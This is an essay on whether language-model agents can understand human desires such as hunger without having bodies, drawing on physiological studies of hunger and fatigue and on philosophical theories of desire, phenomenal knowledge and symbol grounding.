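# Whether language-model agents can understand desire without feeling hunger, fatigue or other drives

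## What hunger and fatigue do, and what reaches a language model

A language model is a computer program that calculates what text is likely to follow a given text. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with a memory and tools, such as a calendar or a web browser, so that its output can book a table or send an email as well as answer a question. People ask these agents to act on what they want, and many of those wants begin in the body, such as wanting lunch, a glass of water or an early night. The agent has no stomach, no blood sugar and no need for sleep. Whether it can still understand wants depends partly on how it works and partly on what a want is. Hunger is a good place to start because physiologists can trace much of its course, from the fat cell to the choice of lunch.

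### From falling energy stores to the urge to eat

Animals stay alive by keeping internal quantities such as temperature, water and stored energy within a livable range, which physiologists call homeostasis. Much of this happens without any decision, as when an overheated animal sweats or a cold one shivers. But a body cannot feed itself automatically. The philosopher Mohan Matthen concludes in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (2023) that the regulation of energy has to work through something the animal wants and chooses to do.

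The body's hunger signals reach the brain through the blood and the nerves. *Brain circuits for promoting homeostatic and non-homeostatic appetites* (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2022) reviews the evidence, most of it from mice. Fat cells release the hormone leptin roughly in proportion to the body's fat, so leptin in the blood falls as fat is lost. The stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which peaks before a meal and falls back within an hour of eating. It falls further after meals with more calories. The vagus nerve carries information to the base of the brain about how much the gut has stretched and what the meal contained. Mice that lack ghrelin still eat about as much ordinary chow as other mice, presumably because other signals compensate.

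Many of these signals converge in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, and especially on a group of cells there called AgRP neurons, after a peptide they produce. Ghrelin raises their activity and leptin lowers it, so they fire strongly in a fasted mouse and become quiet in a fed one. Activating these neurons artificially makes mice eat, and destroying them makes mice on standard chow starve. A second group of hypothalamic cells suppresses eating, and the two groups inhibit each other, like a switch with two stable positions. In one experiment that Ahn and colleagues describe, AgRP neurons kept firing after the ghrelin that had excited them was gone, so the hunger state can outlast its trigger.

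Hunger can also start before there is any shortage. According to Matthen, people get hungry at their usual mealtimes, in front of food that smells good, in company, and when they believe, rightly or wrongly, that they ate less than usual at the last meal. Hunger also ends before energy stores recover. In live recordings reviewed in *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation*, AgRP neurons become less active at the first cues of available food. They stay less active only if signals from the gut follow. Because digestion is slow, an animal that kept eating until its energy stores recovered would eat for hours and take in too much. Matthen concludes that no single fact about the body corresponds to hunger, which comes on when an inborn strategy for keeping up energy stores makes it a good time to eat.

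In people, the brain regions that sense the inner body (interoception) belong to the same network as the regions that regulate it. *Research Spotlight*, from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, describes a study in *Nature Neuroscience* that mapped this network using unusually detailed scans of people at rest. The scans show which regions' signals rise and fall together, but inferring the direction in which signals travel between them relies on earlier anatomical work in other mammals.

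It is harder to measure what the conscious feeling of hunger adds to the chemistry. Kaduk, Kaeber and colleagues (2025), in *Glucose levels are associated with mood*, fitted 90 healthy adults with glucose sensors under the skin for four weeks and asked them up to twice a day how hungry, full, happy and sad they were. Lower glucose went with more hunger and slightly worse mood. Once the analysis included the hunger and fullness ratings, those ratings still predicted mood but glucose did not. The researchers conclude that low glucose worsens mood through the hunger people notice. However, they did not manipulate anyone's diet, and their estimate of how much of the effect runs through felt hunger (68 per cent) has a confidence interval from 17 per cent to far above 100. People also rated hunger and mood in the same sitting, which may partly explain why the ratings are linked. The study still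 supports the modest claim that felt hunger is distinct from blood sugar and more closely linked to mood.

Hunger changes which foods people look at and choose. In *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, March, Ting and colleagues (2026) tested 70 people twice after an overnight fast, once with nothing to eat and once after a protein shake containing a quarter of their daily calories. In each session, participants made 190 choices between tastier and healthier foods while an eye-tracker followed their gaze. They also made 190 choices between a smaller book voucher soon and a larger one later, and 190 between money for themselves and money for a charity. Hungry participants looked longer at the tasty food and chose it more often, and the extra looking statistically accounted for the shift in choice. The researchers had also expected hunger to make people more impatient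 and more selfish, but found no reliable evidence of either.

That null result deserves some caution because hunger's effect in the food task was barely statistically significant, and the estimate for impatience was nearly as large but less certain. The eye movements are better evidence that hunger's effect is specific to food, since hunger shifted gaze in the food task but not in the other two.

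### Fatigue

Fatigue has no counterpart to the glucose sensor. Wylie (2026), in *Towards a domain-general mechanistic model of fatigue*, counts over 250 instruments for assessing it, all of which amount to asking people whether they feel fatigued. He proposes that the brain generates fatigue when the reward for a task is no longer worth the effort. In support, he cites experiments in which people who could earn extra money reported less fatigue than people who could not. But he also found that a trivial letter-recognition task tired people about as much as a demanding memory task, which contradicted his prediction. He attributes this to the effort of staying engaged with such a dull task. That may be right, but he reached the explanation after seeing the data.

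Müller, Milton and colleagues (2026), in *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions*, describe two components of fatigue from earlier experiments on effort. One builds up with exertion and fades during short breaks, while the other keeps increasing through the session despite them. Mental fatigue can also make the same physical task feel harder without changing cardiovascular and metabolic markers, according to *Highlighting the Role of Mental Fatigue as a Health Risk Factor*, a 2026 review.

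Sleepiness seems to have a more definite bodily basis, at least in flies. In *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*, Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues (2025) found that sleep loss alters mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, in the neurons that control sleep. Recovery sleep reversed the changes in the mitochondria's shape.

### Need, drive, felt urge and desire

In everyday speech, "hunger" covers a need, a drive, a felt urge and a desire. A need is a condition the body has to correct, such as low energy stores. A drive is the bodily process that pushes the animal to correct it, which for hunger involves hormones, nerve signals and activity in the hypothalamus. The felt urge is how this process consciously feels in the body, such as a pang. A desire is a state directed at something the agent would bring about or have, such as eating the sandwich in the fridge.

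The need for food and the urge to eat usually occur together, but they are distinct, since either can occur without the other. Matthen discusses a 1968 study in which heavier members of transatlantic flight crews had gone many hours without food but did not want to eat on landing, because it was not mealtime locally. Conversely, some antipsychotic drugs can cause hunger without a need for food. Ahn and colleagues report that activating certain neurons in the lateral hypothalamus makes mice try to consume water, calorie-free sweeteners and even a wooden stick, none of which would repair an energy deficit.

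Matthen holds that hunger is a desire to eat, and that stomach pangs often accompany it but are not part of it; someone hungry at the normal lunch hour often feels nothing in the stomach. Other philosophers deny that hunger is a desire, and whether a desire has to be felt is also disputed.

Many desires, such as wanting to publish a book or wanting a sick friend to recover, do not come from a drive like hunger, which responds to a shortage in the body. They can bring strong feelings, such as dread or excitement, but they are satisfied by events in the world rather than by food or sleep. The desire for a friend's recovery is satisfied when the friend recovers, even if the person who wanted it never finds out. If the lack of a body is the obstacle to a language model's understanding of desire, that obstacle should be greatest for hunger and thirst and much smaller for desires like these.

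### What a language-model agent receives

Developers train a language model on very large collections of text, which software cuts into tokens, units the size of a word or part of one. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, to make the token that actually followed more likely. Later rounds of training favour answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Developers then normally freeze the weights and use the same ones for every user. The training text includes an enormous amount about hunger, from diet forums and medical textbooks to memoirs of famine, but training on what hungry people wrote does not expose the model to the hormone ghrelin.

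In use, the model's input is a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the user's message, and any earlier conversation or stored notes that the surrounding software has added. The model computes a next token, the software appends it to the sequence, and the cycle repeats. If the model outputs a tool command, such as a calendar query, the software runs it and adds the result to the sequence as more tokens.

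No part of this sequence comes from inside a body. The computers draw power and give off heat, and their operators keep the temperature within range, but no power or temperature reading enters the model's input unless someone puts it there. If someone writes that the battery is at 12 per cent or that the agent has gone nine hours without food, the model receives a state description, which is a sentence about a condition in the same format as a sentence about the weather. AgRP neurons can stay active after the ghrelin has gone, but a state description has no lasting effect on the model once the software deletes it and whatever the model wrote in response from the input, because the model's weights are frozen.

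Many current models also accept images and sound, which other components convert into numbers that the model processes alongside the text. A camera can show a plate of food, and a microphone can pick up a person's rumbling stomach. Like eyes and ears, these devices provide information about the outside world, not about conditions inside the model.

Matthen contrasts sight with hunger in animals. Sight supplies facts that serve any purpose, so the same view of a living room can help a person cross it, redecorate it or describe it. Hunger serves only to move the animal to eat, and is itself a motive. A state description is like sight, because it can change what an agent does only if training or an instruction has already disposed the model to respond to such facts.

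### Three senses of understanding a want

Suppose a user tells an agent that can see a calendar and order food, "I haven't eaten since yesterday and my meeting runs until three." The user doesn't use the word "hungry" or ask for anything. Understanding the desire behind the message could mean any of three things.

Understanding could mean being able to predict and explain what a person with that want will do. An agent that understands in this sense will expect the user to want food soon, to take whatever is tasty and nearby, and quite possibly to sit through the meeting anyway. Matthen describes a nearly identical case, in which someone who has had only coffee since seven is hungry at one but skips lunch because a doctoral examination is about to start. A good reply might suggest a sandwich on the way in, or a delivery for five past three. Recommending a restaurant with a two-hour lunch menu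 would show that the agent had failed to predict what the user would do.

Understanding could also mean having the concept of hunger and using it correctly, which requires interpreting the message more carefully. Going without food since yesterday is evidence that the user needs food, but the user may be ill and have no appetite. Even a user who feels hungry may not want to eat, because the fast may be religious or medical. If the next message mentions surgery at four, the agent should stop offering food but still assume that the user is hungry. If the user mentions taking insulin, the need for food may be urgent even if the user doesn't feel hungry. An agent that treats "has not eaten", "is hungry" and "wants to eat now" as the same fact will get at least one of these cases wrong.

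Understanding hunger could also mean knowing what it feels like. It is hard to say what a reply would have to include if its writer had this knowledge. Someone who knows the feeling might write that it sounds miserable and ask whether the user can slip out for five minutes, but people have written such sentences many times, and a model can produce one from their text alone. The reply is therefore poor evidence for or against this kind of understanding, and philosophers disagree about whether it could ever be learned from words.

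Wanting food is separate from all of these. A doctor who has just had lunch can predict what a fasting patient will do, use the concept of hunger correctly and remember the feeling well without being hungry. A hungry newborn can do none of these things. An agent that acts on the user's own want would help the user with the long meeting, and the agent doesn't need to want to eat. Whether an agent that reliably does this has a desire that the user be fed depends on what a desire is.

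## Philosophical theories of desire: must a want be felt?

Someone who wants a cup of tea will usually go and make one. They also tend to enjoy the thought of tea, mind not having any, keep thinking about it, and judge that tea would be a good idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with a similar list, because most theories define desire as one of these items and treat the rest as common side effects. A language-model agent that gets lunch to a busy user does some of these things and, as far as anyone knows, not others, so whether it wants the user to eat depends on the theory.

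### A disposition to act

On the most widely held theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A person can have this disposition without acting on it, as when someone wants a mango but stays on the sofa because the shop is too far away. The theory includes belief to rule out tics, since otherwise anyone who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, notes that this account defines desire by the role it plays alongside belief, not by any particular feeling.

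The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several objections to the theory that desiring something means being disposed to do what you believe will bring it about. Dennis Stampe described a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault, and is so unnerved by this belief that they serve that way. The player has the disposition but doesn't want a double fault. Some philosophers answer that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, and that the player's belief about double faults doesn't have that function. Another objection is that people also act on a judgement of duty without wanting to. People can also want things no action could achieve, such as never having been born, though defenders of the theory can call these wishes rather than desires.

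Suppose an agent is instructed to make sure the user eats today. It checks the calendar, finds that the usual café is closed, tries another, and moves the delivery when a meeting overruns. At each obstacle, it does whatever its information indicates will get the user fed. If that information counts as belief, the action theory implies that the agent wants the user to eat.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, defend this kind of verdict in detail. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. A language model, GPT-3.5, runs each resident using a text file that starts with a description of the resident, including their goals, and grows as the program adds observations. The program selects the relevant records, and the model uses them to plan the resident's day and revise the plan as things happen. One resident, who began with the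 goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the agent's desire with a stored sentence of the form "You desire that P". The sentence has a meaning, it affects what the agent does, and anyone who knows it can predict much of the agent's behaviour. It therefore counts as a desire under representationalism, on which a desire is an inner item that stands for some state of affairs and has the right effects. The agent also has a desire under interpretationism, on which a being has whatever desires best make sense of its behaviour, because its long string of conversations is hard to explain unless it wants the party to happen. They allow that the agent may not have desires if a desire must play the role that scientific psychology finds it playing in humans,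 since the agent works so differently from a human, or if desire requires pleasure.

Like a state description, however, the stored sentence has an effect only because the program feeds it to the model and the model has learned to respond with a suitable plan. The same model would plan equally well for a resident who hated parties. Someone who defines desire by dispositions can accept this, since the desire can belong to the whole system of model, program and file. But editing one line of text would replace the desire with its opposite, which raises the question of how firmly the agent has it.

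Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, leave that question open. They discuss coding agents, which are better examples than the residents of Smallville. These agents now break a large task into parts, write and test code across many files, and change the plan when a test fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of what the agent believes and wants. On the other side, the user sets the agent's goals, and each session starts without memory of earlier ones. The agent's behaviour also comes from a mixture of early training, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's, with no clear ranking among them. Goldstein and Levinstein worry most that small changes in the wording of a request can change a model's output a great deal, whereas an agent with a goal should pursue it by various means in various circumstances.

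Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another is writing. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied behavior. Neither reply has much direct evidence yet, and they call for tests of whether a model's strategies persist when the prompt changes.

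The worry about instability deserves more weight than the worries about externally set goals and memory. Under the action theory, a desire is a disposition to act in certain ways across many circumstances. An agent that gets the user lunch when asked in one way but not when asked in another lacks that disposition. The other two worries are weaker. A waiter can want to get the soup to table six although a customer set that goal, and people don't choose to be hungry either. Memory depends on the surrounding software, and an agent that keeps notes can carry a goal from one session to the next.

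### Goodness, attention and reward

Other theories hold that people want things because they consider them good. On the simplest version, to want something is to believe that it is good. David Lewis argued that this conflicts with standard decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. Rational motivation would have to keep matching the degree of belief that something is good as new evidence came in, but the theory's rules for revising beliefs and desires make the two diverge. Other philosophers have tried to reformulate the idea to avoid the conflict. Stampe and Graham Oddie instead hold that to want something is for it to appear good, in roughly the way that a man can look like Mikhail Gorbachev. This differs from believing that it is good, since a person can believe that a trip to the dentist is good without its appearing good to them.

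A language model can readily produce the judgement that lunch would be good for the user, and give reasons. So if models have beliefs at all, an agent can easily satisfy the belief version of the theory. It is much less clear what would count as something appearing good to an agent, beyond the agent judging it good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises a problem with animals, which is that rats seem to want to get away from cats but don't seem to have any concept of goodness. A theory that attributes wants to a chatbot more readily than to a rat is probably mistaken.

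On T. M. Scanlon's account, a person wants something if the thought of it keeps coming to mind in a favourable light, so that their attention goes insistently to reasons for having it. In language models, "attention" has a different sense, a calculation of how much each token should influence the processing of others. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out something closer to Scanlon's idea, which is that the residents of Smallville consult their goals when deciding whether a new observation deserves notice.

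The "insistently" condition is harder for the agent to meet. In the experiment by March and colleagues, hungry people looked longer at tasty food without anyone reminding them that they were hungry, whereas software has to put the agent's goal back into its input at every step. Scanlon's account doesn't specify where the insistence must come from, so the agent may qualify, but only on a generous reading.

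According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder argues in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) that the familiar signs of desire, including action and pleasure, share a cause in the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine. This system produces a form of unconscious learning that strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward. Schroeder concludes that to want something is to use one's representation of it to drive this learning. Carolyn Morillo had identified the system's activity with pleasure, whereas Schroeder treats pleasure as one of its effects. Some evidence supports him, since certain drugs cause pleasure by other routes and rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy tastes.

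The theory implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel could want sunny days, if it could represent them and learn in the right way. Critics find this hard to accept, since nobody acquires the idea of desire by studying reward learning. Schroeder treats desire like a substance whose real nature science may discover, and that nature may differ from what people assumed.

The later rounds of a language model's training reinforce highly rated answers, which resembles reward learning. But Schroeder requires the system's own representation of the outcome to drive the learning, and in training the score usually comes from outside the model. Once its weights are frozen, an agent that succeeds in getting lunch to the user is no more likely to do the same next week. It can adjust to what worked within a single conversation, though whether that counts as reward learning is debatable. Unless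 it does, the deployed agent appears to want nothing on this theory, for reasons unrelated to its lack of feeling.

Some philosophers hold that a being wants something if it has enough of the typical features of desire, rather than one defining feature. The lunch agent acts in the right way, can judge that lunch is good, and attends to relevant information. But any signs of pleasure it shows could come from its training text, and it doesn't learn from success in a lasting way. The agent is a borderline case on these theories because they rarely specify how many features are enough.

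### Hunger as a desire in its own right

Matthen's account of hunger combines two of these ideas. For him, a desire is a state that, just by occurring, gives its owner a reason to bring something about, though other reasons may outweigh it. He also adapts Schroeder's point about learning. Someone who is hungry in a strange city and finds delicious food down an obscure street is more likely to take that street when hungry there again. Hunger fits both descriptions, so Matthen concludes it is a desire to eat.

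Matthen calls hunger a pure desire because nothing else is mixed in, unlike an itch, which is arguably a sensation in one part of the body together with a desire to scratch there. He also calls it underived, meaning that the hungry animal doesn't work it out from some more general aim. A hungry dog eats without knowing that food restores its energy, or even that eating will make it less hungry. Matthen disagrees with philosophers who hold that people eat to get rid of an unpleasant feeling. He argues that hunger would still move someone to eat even if they knew it would never stop, whatever they ate. Hunger can also be pleasant, or at least not unpleasant, as when someone is waiting for a holiday feast.

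Schroeder derives hunger from a standing desire to keep the body in balance, and he locates that desire in the hypothalamus. Matthen objects that the reward would then be the restored balance, which comes some time after the meal, whereas for rats and people the food itself is rewarding. Patrick Butlin denies that hunger is a desire. He argues from animal experiments that it works less directly, by changing how rewarding food is.

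On Matthen's account, a language-model agent cannot be hungry. He counts a desire to eat as hunger only if it comes from hormonal activity like that of normal appetite, so hunger caused by a drug counts but an urge to snack out of boredom does not. A developer could still tell an agent that its battery is low and instruct it to keep itself running, and the agent could work out that it should recharge. Matthen argues that deriving the desire to eat in this way, from a fact and a general aim, would serve animals badly, since hunger doesn't track any single fact. But he doesn't argue that a desire can't be derived this way.

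The lack of a bodily sense rules out hunger, thirst and other bodily urges, but leaves open whether an agent can want the battery charged or the user fed. If the agent wants to recharge only because it wants to keep running, the first desire derives from the second, and a chain of derived desires has to start with something the agent wants for its own sake. An animal's body supplies some of these starting points. In an agent, the candidates are an instruction or a tendency left by training, and some philosophers deny that a tendency alone can be a desire.

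### Desire as felt attraction

On pleasure-based theories, to want something to be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true and displeasure when it seems false. Galen Strawson supported this view by imagining beings that cannot act but would be pleased by some events and distressed by others. Such beings seem to want things. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, instead defines desire as a disposition to feel pleasure in what one imagines. One objection to all these theories is that pleasure seems to be an effect of getting what one wants, and if it is, it cannot also be the wanting.

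Because these theories appeal to dispositions, they allow for desires that aren't always conscious. A sleeping person, for example, can still want a holiday. But the theories do require a capacity for feeling, so they imply that an agent without that capacity has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini agree that this follows, but reject the theories. They argue that it seems possible to act from duty without any pleasure, and that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could know that they had desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious.

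In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss defend the importance of feeling with a case from Warren Quinn. Radioman is disposed to turn on any radio he sees turned off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he doesn't enjoy turning radios on. His behaviour isn't a reflex, since he will enter a room because he believes it contains radios, but stay out if he believes they are wired to explosives. The action theory implies that he wants the radios on, but Quinn thought the disposition gave Radioman no reason at all to turn them on.

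Smithies and Weiss agree with Quinn. Their argument starts from the claim that a person has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for them, on reflection, to believe that they have one. When radioman reflects, he finds only a tendency, which he has to infer from his own behaviour, and tending to do something doesn't count in favour of doing it. So he has no reason to turn on radios, and since a desire would have given him one, he has no desire to turn them on either. In their view, he lacks a feeling of attraction, which would present turning on radios in a positive light and which he could notice directly. Their examples of such feelings include hunger, which they describe as feeling attracted to eating.

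Each step is open to dispute. Quinn himself held that what radioman lacked was the thought that turning on radios does some good. Smithies and Weiss reply that attraction can provide a reason without that thought. They hold that even an inexplicable yen to drink a can of paint gives someone a reason to drink it, though a far weaker one than the reason not to. Shaw (2021), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, doubts that attraction provides reasons because of how it feels, and looks to its function instead. If function is what matters, an unfelt state with the same function might provide reasons too.

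Smithies and Weiss also concede that a creature with no feelings of attraction or aversion could have states that motivate it exactly as ours motivate us. The lunch agent's behaviour therefore cannot show that it has a desire in their sense. Unlike radioman, the agent can say what is good about the user's having lunch, which could matter on Quinn's diagnosis. On Smithies and Weiss's view, it still has no desire that the user eat, because it has no disposition to feel anything about whether the user eats.

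Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, takes a position between these views by separating two senses of "want". In 1990 President George H. W. Bush said that he hadn't wanted to accept certain demands from the Democrats but had felt he had to in order to reduce the deficit. He did want to accept them in the sense that he was motivated to do so and did, which Mogensen calls behavioural desire. But the prospect didn't appeal to him, so he lacked what Mogensen calls attitudinal desire. Mogensen argues that only attitudinal desires make a person's life go better when they are fulfilled, and that these desires involve positive affect, meaning an emotion or something like one.

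Mogensen doubts that attitudinal desire has to be conscious, even if it requires affect, partly because of experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman. They flashed happy, neutral or angry faces at people too briefly for them to notice, then offered them a drink. The faces changed how much thirsty participants poured and drank, but not how they said they felt. Critics suspect that the participants had feelings too slight or brief to report. The responses were also weak, so they give little support to the idea that someone could have a strong unconscious longing. Mogensen gives that idea only modest credence, and is more confident that attitudinal desire needs affect of some kind.

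The lack of a body matters more directly for this theory than for the others. Several otherwise different theories of emotion hold that emotions involve interoception, the sensing of the body's internal condition. If they are right, and attitudinal desire requires emotion, then a language model without interoception has no attitudinal desires, even if it is conscious. But other theorists of emotion deny that interoception is central, and Mogensen allows that the theories that make it central may describe only how emotion works in living things. The argument also does not count against behavioural desires. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, likewise distinguishes affective desires from goals, but holds that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all human decisions. If so, affective desires and goals could be separated in principle, but people would rarely see one without the other.

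### The philosophical Vulcan

David Chalmers devised a thought experiment about philosophical Vulcans. As Mogensen describes it, a Vulcan is a conscious being much like a human, with serious intellectual and moral goals, except that it never feels happiness, suffering, pleasure or pain. Chalmers introduced these beings to challenge Peter Singer's view that only creatures capable of pleasure or suffering matter morally, since it would seem monstrous to kill any number of Vulcans for some tiny benefit to creatures that have such feelings. The case also tests theories of desire. If a Vulcan has worked on a mathematical proof for thirty years and gets up every morning to continue, but will feel no satisfaction if it succeeds, it is a question whether it wants to find the proof.

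The action theory implies that the Vulcan wants to find the proof. Theories based on goodness imply the same if the Vulcan thinks the proof is worth having, and theories based on attention do if it keeps returning to the reasons for finding the proof. Schroeder's theory allows that the Vulcan wants this if the thought of a finished proof can drive learning without pleasure. Pleasure-based theories imply that the Vulcan wants nothing, however hard it works.

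Mogensen can reply in two ways. First, a being without felt pleasure might still have emotions, because whether an emotion is positive or negative doesn't depend on whether it feels pleasant. People enjoy being frightened by horror films, for example. Second, if the Vulcan has no emotions at all, Mogensen accepts that achieving its goals doesn't benefit it, though it might deserve respect on other grounds. Each reply is compatible with the Vulcan having behavioural desires.

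It seems natural to say that the Vulcan wants to find the proof. A theory that denies this needs another word for the state that organises the Vulcan's thirty years of work, and that word would cover almost everything "want" covers in other people. The intuition isn't fully reliable, because it is hard to picture those years without some interest or stubbornness. Radioman also acts without feeling, yet he seems to want nothing. The difference may be that the Vulcan can say why the proof is worth finding, and its daily work makes sense as part of a larger aim, whereas radioman's tendency is connected to nothing else he cares about. If so, this contrast is some evidence for Quinn's diagnosis over Smithies and Weiss's.

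The Vulcan is conscious, so even if it can want things without feeling pleasure, a being with no experience at all might not be able to. Shelly Kagan imagined robots that have no conscious experience but make art, form friendships and raise families. When a scientist is about to cut open a small robot, its mother pleads with him to stop. Kagan thinks it is obvious that he should, because the robots have preferences that guide what they do. Mogensen shares the reaction but attributes it to the emotion in the mother's pleading. He points out that corporations arguably have preferences too, yet breaking one up doesn't provoke a similar reaction. He also warns against relying much on the case, since it is hard to imagine desperate pleading with no feeling behind it.

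### Having a want and understanding one

These theories describe the person who has the desire, and someone else can represent that person's state correctly without sharing it. If the pleasure theory is true, understanding that a user wants lunch involves knowing that the user is disposed to enjoy eating and to mind going without. An agent could know this and plan around it without being disposed to enjoy anything. Smithies and Weiss's argument similarly depends on readers understanding what moves radioman, though hardly any of them share his tendency.

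If feeling is part of desire, an agent needs to know when the feeling is present. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to a family reunion they are dreading. In Mogensen's terms, the user has a behavioural desire to go but no attitudinal one. If the airline cancels the flight, an agent that assumes users are enthusiastic about every trip they book will express sympathy and rebook at once. An agent that understands the user better will ask whether they still want to go. It has to know that people can pursue something they find unappealing, and recognise when a user is doing so. People write about this at length, and the pleasure theory doesn't rule out a system learning it from their writing.

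The argument that only a being that feels can understand desire, because desire must be felt, also assumes that nobody can represent a feeling they have never had. None of the theories of desire includes that assumption, but which theory is true affects how much a being would miss if it didn't know what wanting feels like. If desire is a disposition to act, such a being could know everything about what desire is and lack only some knowledge of what tends to accompany it. If desire is a disposition to feel attraction, the being would be ignorant of part of desire itself. Whether it could learn that part from words alone depends on how people come to understand feelings, which no theory of desire settles.

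## Philosophical arguments on learning a feeling from words

Someone who had never felt hunger could still read everything people have written about it. Some philosophers doubt that this would be enough to understand hunger, because the reader would still lack the experience. Others worry that a system that has received only text can connect its words only to other words. Still others hold that hunger can mean little to something that cannot starve. These arguments don't all reach the same conclusion about what a language model fails to understand.

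### Mary and the missing experience

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying the world through a black-and-white television. She specialises in vision and learns every physical fact about how people see colour. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. He later gave up that conclusion, but the case still bears on language models because of his earlier claim that no amount of study in the room would have taught Mary what seeing red is like.

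Before Mary sees the tomato, she already knows which wavelengths it reflects and how the eye and brain respond to them. She knows that people call blood and fire engines red, that red looks more like orange than like green, and that someone with red-green colour blindness may pick the unripe fruit. She can predict which tomato a shopper will choose and explain why. She can think about the experience of red as the one people have when they look at tomatoes, and she knows many truths about it. But she doesn't know what the experience is like for the people who have it. In *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), Jackson stressed that her ignorance concerns other people's experiences as much as her own. When she sees the tomato, she realises that she had been missing something about everyone else's mental life.

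Suppose a physiologist has never felt hunger and eats by the clock. Like Mary, she has read everything about her subject, in this case hunger. She could advise the user with the meeting until three as well as anyone. She would lack only the experience of the pang and the pull towards food.

A language model has less to draw on than either woman. Jackson gives Mary every physical fact, whereas a model has only what people wrote, including their mistakes. Mary also has working eyes and has seen black, white and grey. This matters because of an exception David Hume described in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) to his rule that every simple idea copies an earlier experience. He allowed that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one would notice the gap if the others were arranged from dark to light, and could imagine the missing shade. He thought the case too unusual to change his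 rule. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he extended the rule to feelings, claiming that a mild man cannot form an idea of deep-rooted cruelty.

People can try to fill gaps in their experience of hunger in the same way. Someone who has missed lunch but never gone three days without food can use the hunger they know to imagine something worse, though they may get it wrong. A model can learn the order of degrees of hunger from text, since people write that ravenous is hungrier than peckish. Goldstein and Levinstein cite studies in which the arrangement of models' internal colour concepts mirrors the structure of the colours themselves, and blind people learn much of that structure too. But Hume's viewer can fill the gap because he has seen the shades on either side of it. If a model has never felt anything, it has no such experience to start from, even if it knows the order.

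Many physicalists agree that Mary learns something but deny that she learns a new fact. Brian Loar, in *Phenomenal States* (1990), argued that she gains a new concept of an experience she already knew about under a scientific description, as someone might discover that the morning star and the evening star are the same planet. Philosophers call this a phenomenal concept. David Papineau compared using one to quotation, because the thought contains the experience or a copy of it, just as a quotation contains the words it mentions. Only someone who has had the experience can have such a concept. If Loar and Papineau are right, people have both a scientific and a phenomenal concept of hunger, and text can't teach the phenomenal one.

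Derek Ball objects in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* (2009) that Mary had the relevant concept all along. In her room, she could wonder what it is like to see red. Seeing the tomato answers that question, so she must have been able to think it beforehand. She acquired the concept from other speakers, as people acquire most concepts. Ball seems right that Mary could ask the question, which suggests that a text-trained system might have the ordinary concept of hunger too. But Mary could ask what it is like to see red without knowing the answer.

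Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis held that Mary gains no information. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis proposed that knowing what an experience is like is being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. Mary gains these abilities on seeing the tomato, much as someone who has read a cycling manual gains an ability by getting on a bicycle. On this view, a sufficiently complete book would include every fact about hunger. Lewis thought that lessons would not give someone the abilities, but he doubted that experience was strictly the only way to gain them, since surgery or magic could leave the same traces in the brain.

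Earl Conee's reply to Lewis, in *Phenomenal Knowledge* (1994), resembles Hume's case. Martha has seen burgundy and fire red but never cherry red. She is good at picturing a shade halfway between two others, and someone tells her that cherry red is halfway between burgundy and fire red. She can now imagine cherry red, but she doesn't know what it looks like until she does. So being able to imagine a colour is not the same as knowing what it looks like, which is a serious problem for Lewis. The case doesn't show that a language model could learn a feeling from words, though, because Martha had seen the two neighbouring shades.

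Daniel Dennett distrusted the intuition that Mary would learn something new when she first saw colour. In his version of the story, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), her captors try to trick her with a bright blue banana. She spots the trick immediately because she knows exactly how her brain will react to blue and can notice the reaction. Dennett thought that since nobody can really picture knowing everything about colour, nobody should trust their sense of what such knowledge would leave out. Even if he is right, his Mary relies on complete knowledge of colour and on observing her own reactions to it, whereas a language model has neither complete knowledge of hunger nor hunger reactions of its own to observe.

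The argument from experience makes a good case that a model does not learn what hunger feels like from text alone, but it gives no reason to expect the model to misjudge hungry people. Anything about the feeling that changes what people do or say can leave traces in their writing, and a model can learn from those traces. Experiments can test how complete the traces are, for example by comparing models' ratings of words with people's.

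### Words that connect only to words

Stevan Harnad set out a different worry in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would find each character defined by more characters, and would never learn what any of them stands for. Harnad's solution was to tie a basic stock of symbols to categories that the system can pick out through its senses. The system can then learn other symbols from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the words "striped horse", and will know a zebra on first seeing one. Similarly, someone who has been hungry and angry can learn "hangry" from a definition. A model trained only on text doesn't seem to have this basic stock of symbols.

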